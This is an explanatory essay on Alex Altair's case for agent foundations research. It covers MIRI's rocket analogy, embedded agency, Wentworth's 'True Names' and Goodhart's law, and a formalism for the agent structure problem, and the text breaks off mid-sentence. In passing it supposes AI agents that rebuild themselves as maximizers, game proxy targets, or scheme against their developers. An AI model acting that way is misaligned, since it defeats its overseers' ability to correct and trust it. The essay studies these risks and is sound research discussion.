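# Alex Altair's Case for Agent Foundations in AI Alignment

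## Agent foundations and Altair's place in it

Agent foundations is a branch of AI safety research that seeks a mathematical account of what agents are and how they behave. People worried about the risks of advanced AI started the field, and much of its literature is forum posts. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who leads a small group called Dovetail, argues that nobody will be able to align powerful AI reliably until such an account exists.

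The alignment problem is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want. Developers adjust a modern model's huge number of parameters until it scores well in training, rather than writing its behavior line by line, and a model can score well for many different reasons. It may have learned to please its graders, or it may have learned a goal that matches the intended one only in the situations that came up in training. Developers can repair such a defect in a weak system, but the worry is that they won't get the chance to if the system is more capable than they are.

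Most safety researchers do empirical alignment work, in which they train, test or inspect existing models to learn how to interpret them and in what ways they are dangerous. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*, calls this "much more like a standard science" and is glad that people do it. He asks the more general question of what makes something an agent, and wants an answer precise enough to prove theorems about. In *My research agenda in agent foundations* (2023), he compares the answer he hopes for to Newton's *Principia*, which let people answer questions about moving bodies, and to the Church–Turing thesis, which defined what a computer can and can't compute.

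Throughout his writing, Altair uses "optimization" to mean steering a system's state into a small, preferred part of the states it could be in. An agent is roughly a system with a boundary, inputs and outputs, some represented values, a world model (an internal representation that it uses to predict its environment) and a way of choosing actions based on these. These definitions are loose, and Altair regards the looseness as the problem to solve. A ball rolling downhill also ends up in a small set of places, and a cap keeps water inside a bottle. Altair lists both among the examples that a proper theory would have to account for, along with biological evolution, humans and the entire universe.

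Altair uses the word "deconfusion" for the work of making such concepts clear enough to reason about, and says it is the one principle behind all his research choices. The field needs deconfusion because it is pre-paradigmatic, meaning its members haven't agreed on basic concepts, problems or methods. In *About this wiki*, the introduction to Dovetail's research wiki, Altair warns that most researchers would accept very few statements about the field without modification.

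### MIRI's argument: rockets and embedded agents

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, made agent foundations its focus in 2013. The argument Altair cites from it is a dialogue by Yudkowsky, "The Rocket Alignment Problem", which LessWrong's *Agent Foundations* index dates to October 2018. (LessWrong is the forum where most of the texts in this debate appeared.)

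Yudkowsky imagines a world that has airplanes but neither calculus nor Newton's laws. Beth works at a mathematical institute and worries that a rocket pointed at the Moon won't arrive there. Alfonso, a sceptic, wants her to test fins with airplane engineers, or at least to study maps of the Moon. She would rather work out how fast an ideal cannon must fire an ideal cannonball, on a perfectly round Earth with no air, for the ball to circle forever. Alfonso objects that nobody will travel to the Moon by cannon. Beth agrees, but she is alarmed that nobody can answer the cannonball question, because anyone who could plot a course to the Moon would find it easy. She wants to raise the chance of a successful launch above roughly zero, and doesn't expect proofs to make success certain.

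The analogy illustrates the kind of ignorance MIRI has in mind, but it can't show that AI researchers are in that state. Rocket engineers who miss the Moon can also study the miss and launch again, so the case for doing the mathematics first needs the further premise that a failure with AI may be fatal. Altair provides this premise in his agenda, where he says that people may get only one chance to build a safe and aligned system, which makes theory unusually important.

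For the actual confusions behind the metaphor, the main source is *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, then both at MIRI. They contrast two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sits outside it, acts on it only through a controller, and can hold every possible version of the game in his head. Standard theory handles Alexei well. Its showpiece is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent that weighs all computable environments and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI is itself uncomputable, so it could never be a part of any world it considers. Emmy, on the other hand, "is playing real life". She is smaller than her environment, consists of the same stuff, has no clean input and output channels, and can modify herself. Demski and Garrabrant sort the trouble this causes under four headings:

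- Decision theory: what does it mean for Emmy to choose the best action, when her choice is just one more fact about the world?
- Embedded world-models: how does she reason about a world too big to fit in her head, when the true hypothesis isn't among those she can store?
- Robust delegation: how does she build or become a smarter successor that still respects her goals? Corrigibility belongs here, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it or shut it down.
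- Subsystem alignment: how does she search for solutions without creating, perhaps by accident, parts that pursue aims of their own?

The five-and-ten problem, a toy case, shows how serious the problems in decision theory are. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. It knows its own source code and that of its tiny universe. It is programmed to search for a proof that taking the $5 pays better, and to take the $10 if it finds none. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0". If P has a proof, a long enough search finds it, and the agent takes the $5. The first half of P is then true. The second half is also true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So the agent can prove that if P is provable, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, an agent that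 can prove this can also prove P itself. The agent does so and takes the $5.

If the agent tries short proofs first, it takes the $10, but Demski and Garrabrant point out that spurious proofs can be short too. Ordinary probability doesn't solve the problem either, because an agent that is certain it won't take the $10 has to divide by zero to work out what would happen if it did. None of this implies that a real system will choose the smaller sum. People take the $10 without any theory, and part of the puzzle is how. But the example does show that "pick the action with the best consequences", which sounds like a definition of agency, has no settled meaning for an agent that can reason about itself.

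### Wentworth's argument: proxies under pressure

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, reaches the same list of topics from the engineering side. *Why Agent Foundations?* (Wentworth, 2022) begins with what he calls the obvious stupid idea of having people label outcomes as good or bad, then training an AI to produce the good ones. One problem is that people will label some bad outcomes "good", so the AI learns to produce whatever looks good. Another is that even with perfect labels, the AI may learn a goal that matches them only in training. Evolution similarly selected humans for reproduction, yet humans use condoms.

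Neither failure looks serious at first, but both become serious under strong optimization because a proxy stops being a good proxy once it becomes the target (Goodhart's law). Wentworth illustrates this with a story about a Soviet nail factory. When planners rewarded the factory for the number of nails, it made tiny, useless ones, and when they switched to total weight, it made lumps of steel.

He doesn't think this is inevitable. Suppose engineers want to stop a device from leaking its internal signals by radio, and design it so that the leak has zero correlation with those signals. An adversary can still extract information through subtler statistics. For example, if the signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal chance and the leak is its square, the correlation is zero, but a leak of 0 reveals that the signal was 0. The *mutual information*, which is zero only when two variables are independent,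 is about 0.92 bits in this example. If the engineers make that zero instead, the adversary can learn nothing about the signals from the leak. Wentworth calls this kind of formulation a "True Name", a mathematical version of a concept that holds up however hard anyone optimizes against it. He thinks alignment needs True Names for human values or corrigibility, and for the more basic concepts of optimization, goals, world models and abstraction.

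A commenter objected that real systems never have exactly zero mutual information. Wentworth replied that Goodhart problems "are about generalization, not approximation". A short derivation supports this. Suppose a proxy v never differs from the true utility u by more than ε. If option a maximizes v and option b maximizes u, then u(a) ≥ v(a) − ε ≥ v(b) − ε ≥ u(b) − 2ε, so even perfect optimization of the proxy loses at most 2ε of true utility. A proxy does damage when it is accurate only in the cases somebody has checked, because optimization pushes toward the unchecked ones. A theory's formulation can therefore be slightly wrong as long as the error is small everywhere, which is a little weaker than the requirement the phrase "True Name" suggests.

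Whether alignment needs such formulations is less certain. Wentworth notes that markets and reputation solved the nail problem long before anyone had a theory of markets, and that one-time pads, a method of encryption, were secure before anyone could prove it. People might stumble on working alignment techniques in the same way. He answers that they might also stumble on broken ones and not find out until too late, since failures in both the nail and encryption cases look fine at first glance. That is a good reason to want the theory, but it doesn't prove that alignment needs it, and Wentworth thought the post "mostly fails" to convey the intuitions behind his view.

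In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth (2024) later addressed why so few people work on these questions. He compares safety researchers to the drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight because that is where the light is. His main explanation is selection. In his example, Alice spends months on a hard problem, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves into governance, while Bob picks an easy problem, produces some results, and keeps his funding. As this happens across a field, most of those who remain work on easy problems, whether or not those problems matter. He also offers a psychological explanation, in which newcomers glimpse the hard part of a problem, see no way to start, and flinch back toward something tractable. As a remedy, he proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc.

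Wentworth says in the post that he takes the streetlighting for granted, which limits what the post can add to the case for theory. One reviewer on the forum replied that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible prioritization by tractability, and that he was wrong about the technical background of scholars in MATS, a training program for alignment researchers. Another found the selection and flinching models insightful. The selection model fits both Wentworth's view and the first reviewer's, since Wentworth grants that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones.

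### MIRI's change of course

By the time Wentworth wrote that, MIRI had given up its agent foundations team. From 2017 it had put its main effort into engineering-heavy research while keeping the agent foundations group at the same size. Nate Soares, who then led the institute, judged in December 2020 that the engineering work had "largely failed". In MIRI's strategy update of January 2024, the new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, put policy and public communication ahead of research. He thought it very unlikely that alignment research would succeed in time to prevent human extinction. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of his colleagues more than they expected, and in a fall 2023 poll most MIRI researchers gave a median of nine years until artificial general intelligence. Politicians and the public had also proved more willing to listen than MIRI had assumed. Harlan Stewart (2024), in MIRI's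 *April 2024 Newsletter*, wrote that MIRI now hoped for intergovernmental agreements to halt frontier AI development "for a very long time". By May, MIRI's stated objective was to persuade major powers to shut down that development worldwide.

MIRI (2024) announced in June that the Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month and continue independently. Soares and Yudkowsky had sponsored the team but had grown "increasingly pessimistic about this type of work yielding significant results" soon enough. MIRI's leadership considered giving the team a new focus or hosting it as a separate group with its own restricted funding, but decided against both. Demski posted "Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding" that August.

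MIRI cited the shortage of time and the difficulty of the problem. Soares and Yudkowsky went furthest. In their view, humanity shouldn't attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability and should enhance human intelligence first. Nobody at MIRI withdrew the claim that alignment requires a better theory, so the rocket argument is unchanged. But the people who made that argument no longer expect the mathematics to be ready before advanced AI is built, and anyone who continues the work has to explain why they are wrong or why it is worth doing anyway. One reply to the strategy update was that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever tried an original line of attack, many of them with similar assumptions, which is weak evidence that the problem is hopeless. According to a comment under Wentworth's postmortem, however, many people concluded from MIRI's defeat that any approach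 of this kind was doomed.

### Altair and his texts

Altair had been working alone for more than two years when the team left. He is a former MIRI fellow and MATS scholar, and Dovetail's *Contributors* page describes him as a "two-time college dropout". In 2024 he led a project at AI Safety Camp, where newcomers join a research team. He began working on agent foundations full time at the start of 2022. In mid-2023 he compared his stage to the start of a PhD, and his level in mathematics to that of someone halfway through the first semester of graduate school. He already thought that one more person would do more good by working to slow AI down than by working on agent foundations. He stayed with theory because he is comparatively good at it, though he leaves decision theory, the most MIRI-like part of the subject, to others.

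Dovetail formed around Altair. *Agent Foundations: Paradigmatizing in Math and Science* (Trim, 2025) quotes its mission, which is to help humanity through the creation of powerful AI "through foundational mathematics research". In 2025 Dovetail listed four contributors besides Altair: a physicist with a doctorate, a master's student and two undergraduates. It has run fellowships since Altair advertised one in September 2024, and in January 2026 he announced talks by its latest fellows.

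He has never set out his case in one place. These are the texts that carry it:

- June 2023: *My research agenda in agent foundations*, on his questions, his methods and what he leaves out.
- December 2023: a forum comment on how the field relates to the alignment problem.
- April 2024: "Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem", on when a system that behaves like an agent must be built like one, a question Wentworth had raised in 2022.
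- The Dovetail wiki, undated, which locates the group's research for readers who already know the field of AI risk.
- August 2025: *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*, on why he runs no experiments.

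## Why Altair thinks alignment needs a theory of agents

The most compact version of Altair's argument is his reply to a reader of *My research agenda in agent foundations*. The reader wondered why someone who wants to know what real AI agents will be like wouldn't study current neural networks. Altair answered that he doesn't necessarily expect a whole new kind of AI, and that he wants to influence which agents people build, rather than just predict them. His reply and the agenda together give this argument:

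1. People worked out why AI could be an existential risk before neural networks were obviously useful for anything. So, Altair says in the reply, the danger doesn't come from anything particular to current systems. It comes from general properties of intelligence and agency.
2. These arguments are intuitive. In the same reply, he says the intuition is good enough for people to know that the arguments are correct, but not good enough to help them build a safe AI.
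3. People may get only one chance to build a safe and aligned system. In the agenda, Altair calls this the main difference between AI and other sciences, where experiments and prototypes are critical to progress.
4. So somebody has to find the mathematics behind the intuitions first. In the reply, he wants formal results about how a powerful AI could be safe even in principle, and after that, versions of existing systems with the same properties.

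By August 2025, in *Agent foundations*, he was calling this "the type of research we have to do to get a good future".

### How well the premises hold up

On Dovetail's wiki, which he wrote alone and whose claims about agents he labels as opinion, Altair argues that agency itself is dangerous. In *Agents are dangerous*, he argues that an agent can aim for any outcome its world model can represent. A thermostat can only steer the temperature, but an agent that learns more about the world can steer more things. If it learns that it is part of the world, it can also change its own design. It may work out that a design closer to an ideal maximizer would choose actions with higher expected value by its current values, which gives it a reason to rebuild itself that way.

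This argument doesn't depend on neural networks or how people train them, which supports the first premise. However, Altair adds that it is "very unclear" how the argument applies to a system with only approximately the structure of an agent, and any agent people build will probably be like that. If the serious risks turned out to come from quirks of current training methods, researchers would do better to study those methods than to develop a general theory.

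The second premise is that people can know an argument is correct while its central concepts are still vague. This is possible because a warning needs less precision than a plan. Someone can know that the ice on a lake is unsafe in April without knowing where to step. Dovetail's *Our research agenda* takes this view of the existing arguments, which it says give little precise guidance except not to go forward at all. Altair also concedes there that the arguments are far from widely accepted, including among machine learning engineers. He hopes theorems would help developers build safer systems, help the different parties coordinate, and give regulations more legitimacy.

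Theorems could also undermine the warning by showing that the classic arguments apply to fewer systems than Altair believes. In a critical comment on *Agent foundations*, one forum user asked Altair whether he had a complete answer to what "coherence arguments" prove. These arguments are supposed to show that an agent that avoids self-defeating choices must act as if it were maximizing a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes. The commenter thinks people resemble agents in some ways and not in others, and that working out which aspects of cognition are agent-like may be the most important question of all.

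Altair's argument depends most on the one-chance premise. Without it, trial and error could supply the guidance that intuition can't. Developers would build a system, see how it goes wrong, and fix the next one. Theory would still be useful, but they could do without it, as people have in much of engineering.

Two weaker arguments for theory would hold even without the one-chance premise. In *Why Agent Foundations?*, Wentworth explicitly sets aside whether the first powerful AI leaves room for another try. He worries about failures that people don't notice, and extra attempts don't help with those. Matt MacDermott gives the other argument in *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations* (2023), a forum dialogue with Nora Ammann and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel. He says that most stories about misaligned AI involve agents pursuing goals that people don't want them to pursue. He argues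 that existing formal accounts of agency don't help much with this and few people have tried to write better ones, so it seems worth trying. He doesn't conclude that the theory has to come first.

Even if the premise is true, it makes things harder for theorists too. A design proved safe on paper is still a first attempt when a company builds it, and the proof helps only if its assumptions are true of the real system.

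Needing a formal theory also doesn't mean that we can find one. The same critic suspects that most intuitive ideas never get a neat definition, and that computation is a rare exception. A commenter under the agenda argued similarly that any interesting intelligent system is complex enough for people to model it in many ways, none of them completely right. Altair's evidence on the other side, from the wiki page *Agent*, is that several lines of inquiry have converged on the same concept of an agent. This is some evidence that the concept is a natural one, though less if the researchers have been reading each other's work. His premises make a good case for attempting the theory, but they don't show that there is no good future without it.

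### Four ways a theory could help

Altair admits that it is very hard to see how papers in category theory would cause programmers at OpenAI to type different things. In the undated wiki page *How theory can help AI safety*, he replies that people look for too direct a connection and describes four ways theories have been useful.

The most demanding way to apply a theory is direct calculation. Newton used his own theory to calculate the paths of projectiles, the tides and the drag on moving bodies. An engineer who applies it today first describes a situation in the theory's terms, in as much detail as the job requires, and then uses the equations to get numbers. The engineer can treat a planet as a point with a mass, but may have to treat a bridge as a mesh of small pieces that bend. The equivalent for AI would be something like using a model's design and training to calculate what it will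 do. Altair calls direct calculation the "golden standard" of applicability, but doesn't really expect agent foundations to reach it.

A theory can also prove that something is possible. Physicists had observed that radioactive materials give off a lot of energy, but they didn't know where it came from. Einstein's equation E = mc² strongly suggested that it came from a loss of mass too small to measure at the time. This meant that people could, in principle, get enormous amounts of energy out of matter, which gave them a reason to keep studying radioactivity. In Altair's parallel example for AI, a mathematical description of a corrigible architecture would give engineers a strong reason to build systems that follow it.

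This comparison is a bit generous to agent foundations. E = mc² wasn't a design for a reactor, and physicists still had to discover the structure of the nucleus in laboratories. A specification that engineers could follow would be much more than a proof that corrigibility is possible, and closer to the direct calculation that Altair doesn't expect.

Chaos theory is his example of the opposite kind of result, a proof that something is impractical. In a chaotic system, small errors in measuring the starting state grow exponentially. An error that doubled every two days, for instance, would grow more than 30,000-fold in a month. Scientists can combine the theorems with observations of what kind of system the weather is to calculate how fast forecasts get worse, and so justify not trying to predict the weather a month ahead.

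Altair considers an AI system that approximately maximizes a utility function that doesn't quite match human values, and asks what the probability distribution is over how good the future will be in the limit. Many researchers' beliefs about AI risk depend on the answer, but he says nobody has a theorem to justify their beliefs.

A series of forum posts about "catastrophic Goodhart", which Altair commented on, gives partial results on what happens to an outcome's true value when people select for a proxy. In a simple version, the proxy score is V + X, where V is the true value and X is an independent error, and people keep only the outcomes that score above some threshold. If huge errors are much more common than huge true values, then as the threshold rises, almost all of the top scores come from error, and the average V among the kept outcomes falls back to what it was without selection.

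Altair likes the methods but objects to the word "catastrophic", because a result as good as no optimization just leaves people where they started. He worries that a company like OpenAI could read the theorem as proof that the worst case is harmless. By catastrophe he means an outcome far worse than average, such as an AI using people's atoms for something else, and he suspects that the same methods could identify when that happens. Errors that are small everywhere, by contrast, do little damage. "Slightly wrong values" could therefore mean almost no loss, wasted effort or disaster, and the theorem Altair wants would have to distinguish these cases by the kind of error.

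Altair expects the most from qualitative laws, which describe how a system behaves without giving exact numbers. Software engineers prefer an algorithm whose running time grows with the square of its input size to one whose running time grows with the cube, without counting the exact steps. For a million items, at a billion steps a second, the first would take about 17 minutes and the second about 32 years. The chance of getting only heads halves with every flip of a fair coin, so nobody needs the exact figure to know that it is tiny after "a bunch" of flips.

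Altair hopes to prove, from reasonable assumptions about an agent's environment and values, that the probabilities of some outcomes shrink exponentially toward zero, or that some expected values grow without limit. He imagines, for example, finding a reinforcement learning strategy that produces corrigible agents with "positive measure", meaning a probability above zero. That probability could still be as small as one in a trillion, so he adds that further work would have to establish a lower bound before anyone could recommend how to write the training code.

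His critic on the forum points out a similar weakness in complexity theory. An algorithm can be fast in the mathematical sense and still be useless if the constants that the theory ignores are enormous. Programmers can find this out by running the algorithm, and alignment researchers would need a comparable check before relying on a law about corrigible agents.

Dovetail makes three bets about how theorems can help with real systems. The first is that an AI's safety depends largely on general properties of its architecture, such as how strongly it optimizes, whether its effects stay within a limited domain, and how close it is to an ideal agent. The second is that mathematics is a more efficient way to understand these properties than exploring existing models. The third is that people can apply the conclusions to the systems society builds.

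The bet that the theory can be applied has the least support so far. When Altair advertised a fellowship in *Work with me on agent foundations* (2024), he described his research as purely mathematical and not about machine learning as such, but said that the theorems "should apply to ML systems". Applying a theorem to a particular trained network requires checking that the network satisfies the theorem's assumptions. Altair's agenda includes the still-open question of how to tell whether a machine learning system is or contains an agent.

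### The comparison with climate science

In December 2023, Altair commented on *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations* to clarify how the field relates to alignment. He called the relationship historical, because the field's founders came from alignment, and motivational, because they hope to make progress on it. But he didn't think it should be technical, meaning that agent foundations would directly answer how to make AI beneficial. He compared the field to climate science. A climate scientist very likely joined the field to help reduce the harm from climate change, but their daily work is to understand the climate. The daily work of agent foundations would likewise be to understand agents.

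Ammann had warned about this in the dialogue, having seen researchers become too focused on "the puzzles of agency" without being able to connect them to AI risk. Some ways of studying agency are more relevant to alignment than others, so she wanted researchers to have a strong enough signal from alignment to guide their search. MacDermott agreed, and wondered whether "alignment theory" would be a better focus for researchers from other fields. They could learn the basic problems of alignment first, then study agency only if it looked like a good way to work on them.

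Thomas Kwa, another alignment researcher, went further in the comments. He thinks a field gets a paradigm when researchers with many viewpoints develop a sense of which problems are important, then try different approaches until one solves many of those problems. He wanted a discussion that began by listing the most important problems in agent foundations as specifically as possible. He thought it was unnecessarily helpless to recruit newcomers in the hope that they would bring totally new agendas.

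The comparison with climate science is weakest on how the research would be applied. Climate scientists can leave applications to others because it is fairly clear how a government would use an estimate of how much a ton of carbon dioxide warms the planet, but it is much less clear how an AI company would use a definition of an agent. The harm from climate change also determines many of the questions climate scientists ask.

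In practice, Altair is closer to Ammann than his comparison suggests. His agenda includes only problems whose solutions could plausibly help with AI risk, and he says he regularly checks that his ideas could still apply to machine learning in principle. He also agrees with much of what Kwa says about paradigms. In undated forum comments, Altair writes that it is far easier for a group to agree that something doesn't work than on what it fundamentally is, so solving recognized problems is what usually establishes a paradigm. He thinks logical induction, MIRI's method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements nobody has proved yet, is an exception, because it solved an important problem but hasn't led to further progress. He still thinks individual scientists should choose ideas mostly by whether they are getting closer to understanding what is going on, and occasionally check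 whether those ideas will solve anything.

The forum user aysja defended this kind of work in a 2025 reply to the critic of *Agent foundations*, who had argued that most elegant mathematics never becomes useful and that people only remember the exceptions. aysja listed concepts that came from philosophical or mathematical thinking, including Galileo's instantaneous velocity, Szilard's resolution of Maxwell's demon, information theory and Turing machines. aysja argued that such concepts account for a very large share of scientific progress, so the approach can be worth it even if most attempts fail.

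But several of these thinkers were working on specific problems. Turing was answering Hilbert's question of whether a mechanical procedure could decide if any given statement of logic is provable. Szilard was trying to resolve a paradox, and Shannon worked on communication at a telephone company's laboratory. The list supports patience with conceptual work, but also Kwa's request for specific problems.

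### What he doesn't claim

Altair uses proofs to understand how systems behave, not to build provably safe AI. Dovetail isn't pursuing formal verification, which means proving that a piece of software meets its specification. Developers could use a theorem about a whole class of agents to identify designs to avoid, even if it didn't guarantee that any particular system is safe.

He also doesn't think that everyone should do theory. He wrote in 2025 that AI safety "needs a million different people doing a million different jobs", and that agent foundations is one of them. In a footnote to the agenda, he notes that people are building artificial general intelligence anyway, so it is critical for a second group to work out as quickly as possible what those people are building and to keep it safe. He says experiments and better instruments are still essential for that group. The idea that the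 formal work has to come first therefore applies to designing a safe system from an understanding of agents, and not to looking after existing systems, which can't wait for the theory.

Altair's view that one more person would do more good by slowing AI down is consistent with his argument. He expects even incremental results to take years, so the theory can only help if AI development is slow enough. He doesn't think anyone has any part of AI safety handled, including policy, and says that if he worked on policy, he would be hoping somebody else was doing agent foundations.

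Altair thinks the best chance of a good future is to use less powerful AI as a tool for uploading or upgrading human minds. He doesn't see a successful path where a single AI figures out human values and maximizes them across the universe. His research problems fit this view, since he asks whether a powerful optimizer's effects could stay within a limited domain, as a container holds back potential energy, and doesn't seek a formal definition of human values.

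### Altair, MIRI and Wentworth

Altair shares MIRI's interest in agents that are part of the world they act on. To study them, he needs a mathematical world whose state can contain the agent, so he uses dynamical systems theory, which studies how states change over time. He regards decision theory and game theory as core topics but leaves them out because MIRI has covered them comparatively well, they have never interested him much, and they don't feel important for answering his questions.

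A bigger difference is which agents he wants to understand. Some researchers in the field ask what an ideal agent should do, and much of MIRI's work is about this. Altair asks which systems are agents at all, including badly organized ones. In *Agent*, he allows for an agent whose boundary is fuzzy, whose inputs change over time, or whose world model is mixed up with its planning. He wants a theory that covers the whole "space" of agents and lets researchers describe a system as having some degree of agent structure. Researchers would define the ideal agent first, then use it as a reference point and treat other agents as some distance from it. Altair uses AIXI as this reference point but finds it insufficient as a theory.

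This approach suits neural networks, because any agent inside one is likely to be messy. But unlike a theory of ideal agents, it requires someone to define a system's distance from the ideal, and then show that a system close to the ideal behaves like it.

Altair can't ignore the ideal agent either, given his own argument about self-modification. If agents have a reason to rebuild themselves as better maximizers, the ideal may describe what dangerous systems turn into. MIRI's questions about agents that reason about themselves and build their own successors would then matter for his theory too.

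Altair is closer to Wentworth, whose True Names cover much of the same ground and also include human values. Wentworth's test for a definition is stricter. In *Why Agent Foundations?*, he says the real test is to show, both mathematically and empirically, that systems that satisfy the definition have the other properties people expect. Altair hasn't yet found a use for the empirical part of this test.

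The two also share the conjecture that a system that behaves like an agent probably has the structure of one. Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* traces it within the field to a short 2019 post by Garrabrant, and says it became popular after Wentworth described his own version and offered a bounty for progress.

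## The agent structure problem as an example of the theory he wants

The agent structure problem is the question of when agent-like behavior implies agent structure. The behavior is optimization that works across many environments, and people can judge it from outside the system. The structure is a world model, represented values, and a planning process that uses both. According to Dovetail's undated wiki page *Behavior versus structure*, a system that behaves like an agent on some inputs may not do so on others, but one with agent structure will. Developers can only test some inputs, so they would like to know what the behavior they see implies about a system's internal structure.

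When Garrabrant raised the question in 2019, he mostly expected the answer to be no. He thought trying to make the answer yes might at least show how to define the terms. He also allowed the structure to be somewhere in the system's history. For example, a giant look-up table, which lists an action for every possible sequence of observations, does no planning, but perhaps only an agent could have filled it in.

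Wentworth's version, from 2022, is stricter. He wants the planning process to be a real module inside the system, which takes in a problem, puts out a plan, and exchanges almost nothing else with the rest of the system. He doesn't count a proof that a system acts *as if* it had a world model. He also rules out solutions that assume the system can see the whole state of its environment, because the theory has to be able to describe the everyday world. Dovetail credits Wentworth with the bounty, but he credits the original prize to Thomas Kwa and offered, on certain conditions, to judge entries for other people's prizes.

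A commenter replied that for any agent that separates modelling from planning, someone could write a program that arrives at the same plan without separating them. The program would keep sampling temporary world models and adjusting its plan to them, but never store a settled model. This takes more computation, so the commenter thought it would be very interesting to prove that the most efficient version has to separate the two. If the commenter is right, good performance alone can't guarantee Wentworth's modules, and a theorem needs a further condition, such as a limit on the system's resources.

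### Altair's formalism

Altair's AI Safety Camp team of six worked on the problem for a few hours a week in early 2024. They ran out of time before finding a theorem, so he published a loose formalism instead.

The intuition behind it is that succeeding in many environments is hard without a world model. In a maze without loops, a policy (anything that takes in observations and puts out actions) can always get out by following the left wall, without knowing anything about the maze. But suppose a lever opens the exit in half of the environments and locks it in the other half. No fixed response to the lever works in both, so the policy has to find out which kind of environment it is in and remember this until it acts. The more varied the environments, the more the policy has to infer and remember, and the more useful it becomes to predict what each action would do. However, a long list of separate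 rules could also succeed in these environments, so the intuition needs a proof.

Altair builds the formal version in five steps:

1. The environment has a state and the policy has a memory. At each time step, the environment sends the policy one bit, the observation. The policy updates its memory and sends back one bit, the action, and the environment then updates its state.
2. Every policy runs in every environment of some large class. The number perf(π, t) measures how well policy π has done across all of them by time t. Altair's most natural candidate is expected utility, with each environment weighted by how likely it is.
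3. A filter removes policies that perform badly and policies whose description is longer than n bits. Only finitely many scores are possible by time t, so a threshold that kept rising would eventually remove every policy. Altair therefore measures performance by δ, the shortfall from the ideal.
4. The number struct(π), between 0 and 1, measures how much agent structure a policy has. An ideal agent scores 1, and a look-up table perhaps 0.
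5. The theorem he hopes for would provide a function ε such that every policy left after the filter has struct(π) ≥ 1 − ε(t, δ, n).

The inequality is trivially true if ε is always 1. It is interesting only if ε shrinks toward zero as policies run for longer and come closer to ideal performance. Altair writes that δ goes to infinity here, but δ is a shortfall, so he evidently means δ → 0.

In this setup the policy stands outside its environment, like Demski and Garrabrant's Alexei rather than Emmy. Altair accepts this simplification because embedded agents seem much harder to study.

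### The look-up table

Altair limits the length of descriptions to exclude look-up tables, which could otherwise get a perfect score with no structure. With one-bit observations, there are two possible histories after one step, four after two steps, and so on. A table that covers every history up to t steps therefore has 2 + 4 + … + 2^t = 2^(t+1) − 2 entries, and each entry takes one bit, the action. Suppose the limit is 10,000 bits. An incompressible table fits at t = 12, when it takes 8,190 bits, but not at t = 13, when it takes 16,382. Even a much higher limit adds few steps. A trillion parameters of 16 bits each could store such a table for only 42 steps.

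A short policy that keeps performing well after that must exploit some regularity in its environments. Altair expects the structure of a policy to come from this compression. But passing the filter doesn't show that a policy contains a world model and a planning process. The wall-following rule is also a very short description of a successful policy, so the argument depends heavily on choosing environments where such tricks fail. The filter may not exclude the tangled program either, because that program needs extra computing time and Altair limits only description length.

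The other limitation is that most of the terms don't have definitions yet. Altair says his statement isn't even a conjecture, since he has only specified what kind of input and output each function has. The biggest gap is struct. Defining it requires saying what makes part of a program a world model or a planning process, and how to score a messy program that only roughly has one. This is much of what Altair wanted to learn from the problem. Garrabrant pointed out in 2019 that the claim could also be circular, since anyone can make it true by defining agent-like behavior as whatever only agents can produce.

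### Why Altair would welcome either answer

If the conjecture is mostly true, people could put a lower bound on how agentic a system is just by observing its behavior. Dovetail suggests that the training loss of a machine learning model, which developers already measure, could be translated into the kind of performance the theorem needs. Altair imagines using a model's number of parameters, running time and performance to tell someone the minimum amount of agent structure it contains. He also hopes that work on the problem would let researchers formalize the counting arguments they use to estimate how likely training is to produce a model that schemes against its developers.

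A proof would also support the definition of an agent that it used. Altair compares this to Claude Shannon's derivation of his measure of information from a few intuitive axioms, which convinced people that it was the right measure. Dovetail's undated *Defining agents* adds that detecting agents would probably involve locating their world models and values, which would help researchers interpret a system or redirect its planning process toward a different goal.

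If the conjecture is false, some systems perform reliably well in many environments without being agents. Dovetail considers such systems less dangerous. Knowing how to build them would reduce the "alignment tax", the disadvantage of choosing a safe design over an unsafe one.

The benefits of a disproof are less certain than this suggests. A system that robustly steers the world toward a bad outcome does harm whatever its internal structure, so a high-performing non-agent is safer only if it lacks some further danger that comes with agent structure, such as pursuing its goal in situations nobody tested. Even if one such policy exists, training might not find it. And according to Wentworth, a proof can use any one mathematical framework that plausibly fits the real world, but a disproof has to work for all of them, because a counterexample in only one may be a quirk of that framework.

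### Extracting a world model from behavior

The closest established results are two theorems from Google DeepMind, and both concern only the world model. Both show that an observer who knows an agent's goals can reconstruct its environment from its choices.

For example, suppose an agent has to guess whether a hidden switch is on. The switch is on 30% of the time, so the agent guesses "off". Someone then tells the agent a probability q, forces the switch on with that probability, and otherwise leaves it alone. The chance that the switch is on becomes 0.3 + 0.7q, which passes one half at q = 2/7. An observer who sees the agent change its guess at that value of q can calculate the 30%.

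Richens and Everitt (2024) extended this idea to whole networks of causes and effects in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They assume that the agent makes the best decision under every mixture of "local interventions", which change a variable without reference to any of the others. For almost all such networks, the agent's decisions reveal the probabilities of all the variables that affect its utility and the causal links between them, including variables it never observes. If its decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the network recovered from them is approximate and may lack weak links.

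This makes the strong assumption that the agent can cope with interventions on every variable in its environment. The theorem also covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, so for now it leaves out steering. For example, it applies to a doctor who estimates patients' risks, but not to one whose treatment changes how the patients do. Richens and Everitt made this restriction mainly to simplify the proofs, and they expect that they could remove it.

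In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues did study agents that steer. Their environment has finitely many states, and the agent always sees the current one. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. For any goal it is given with up to n sub-goals, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

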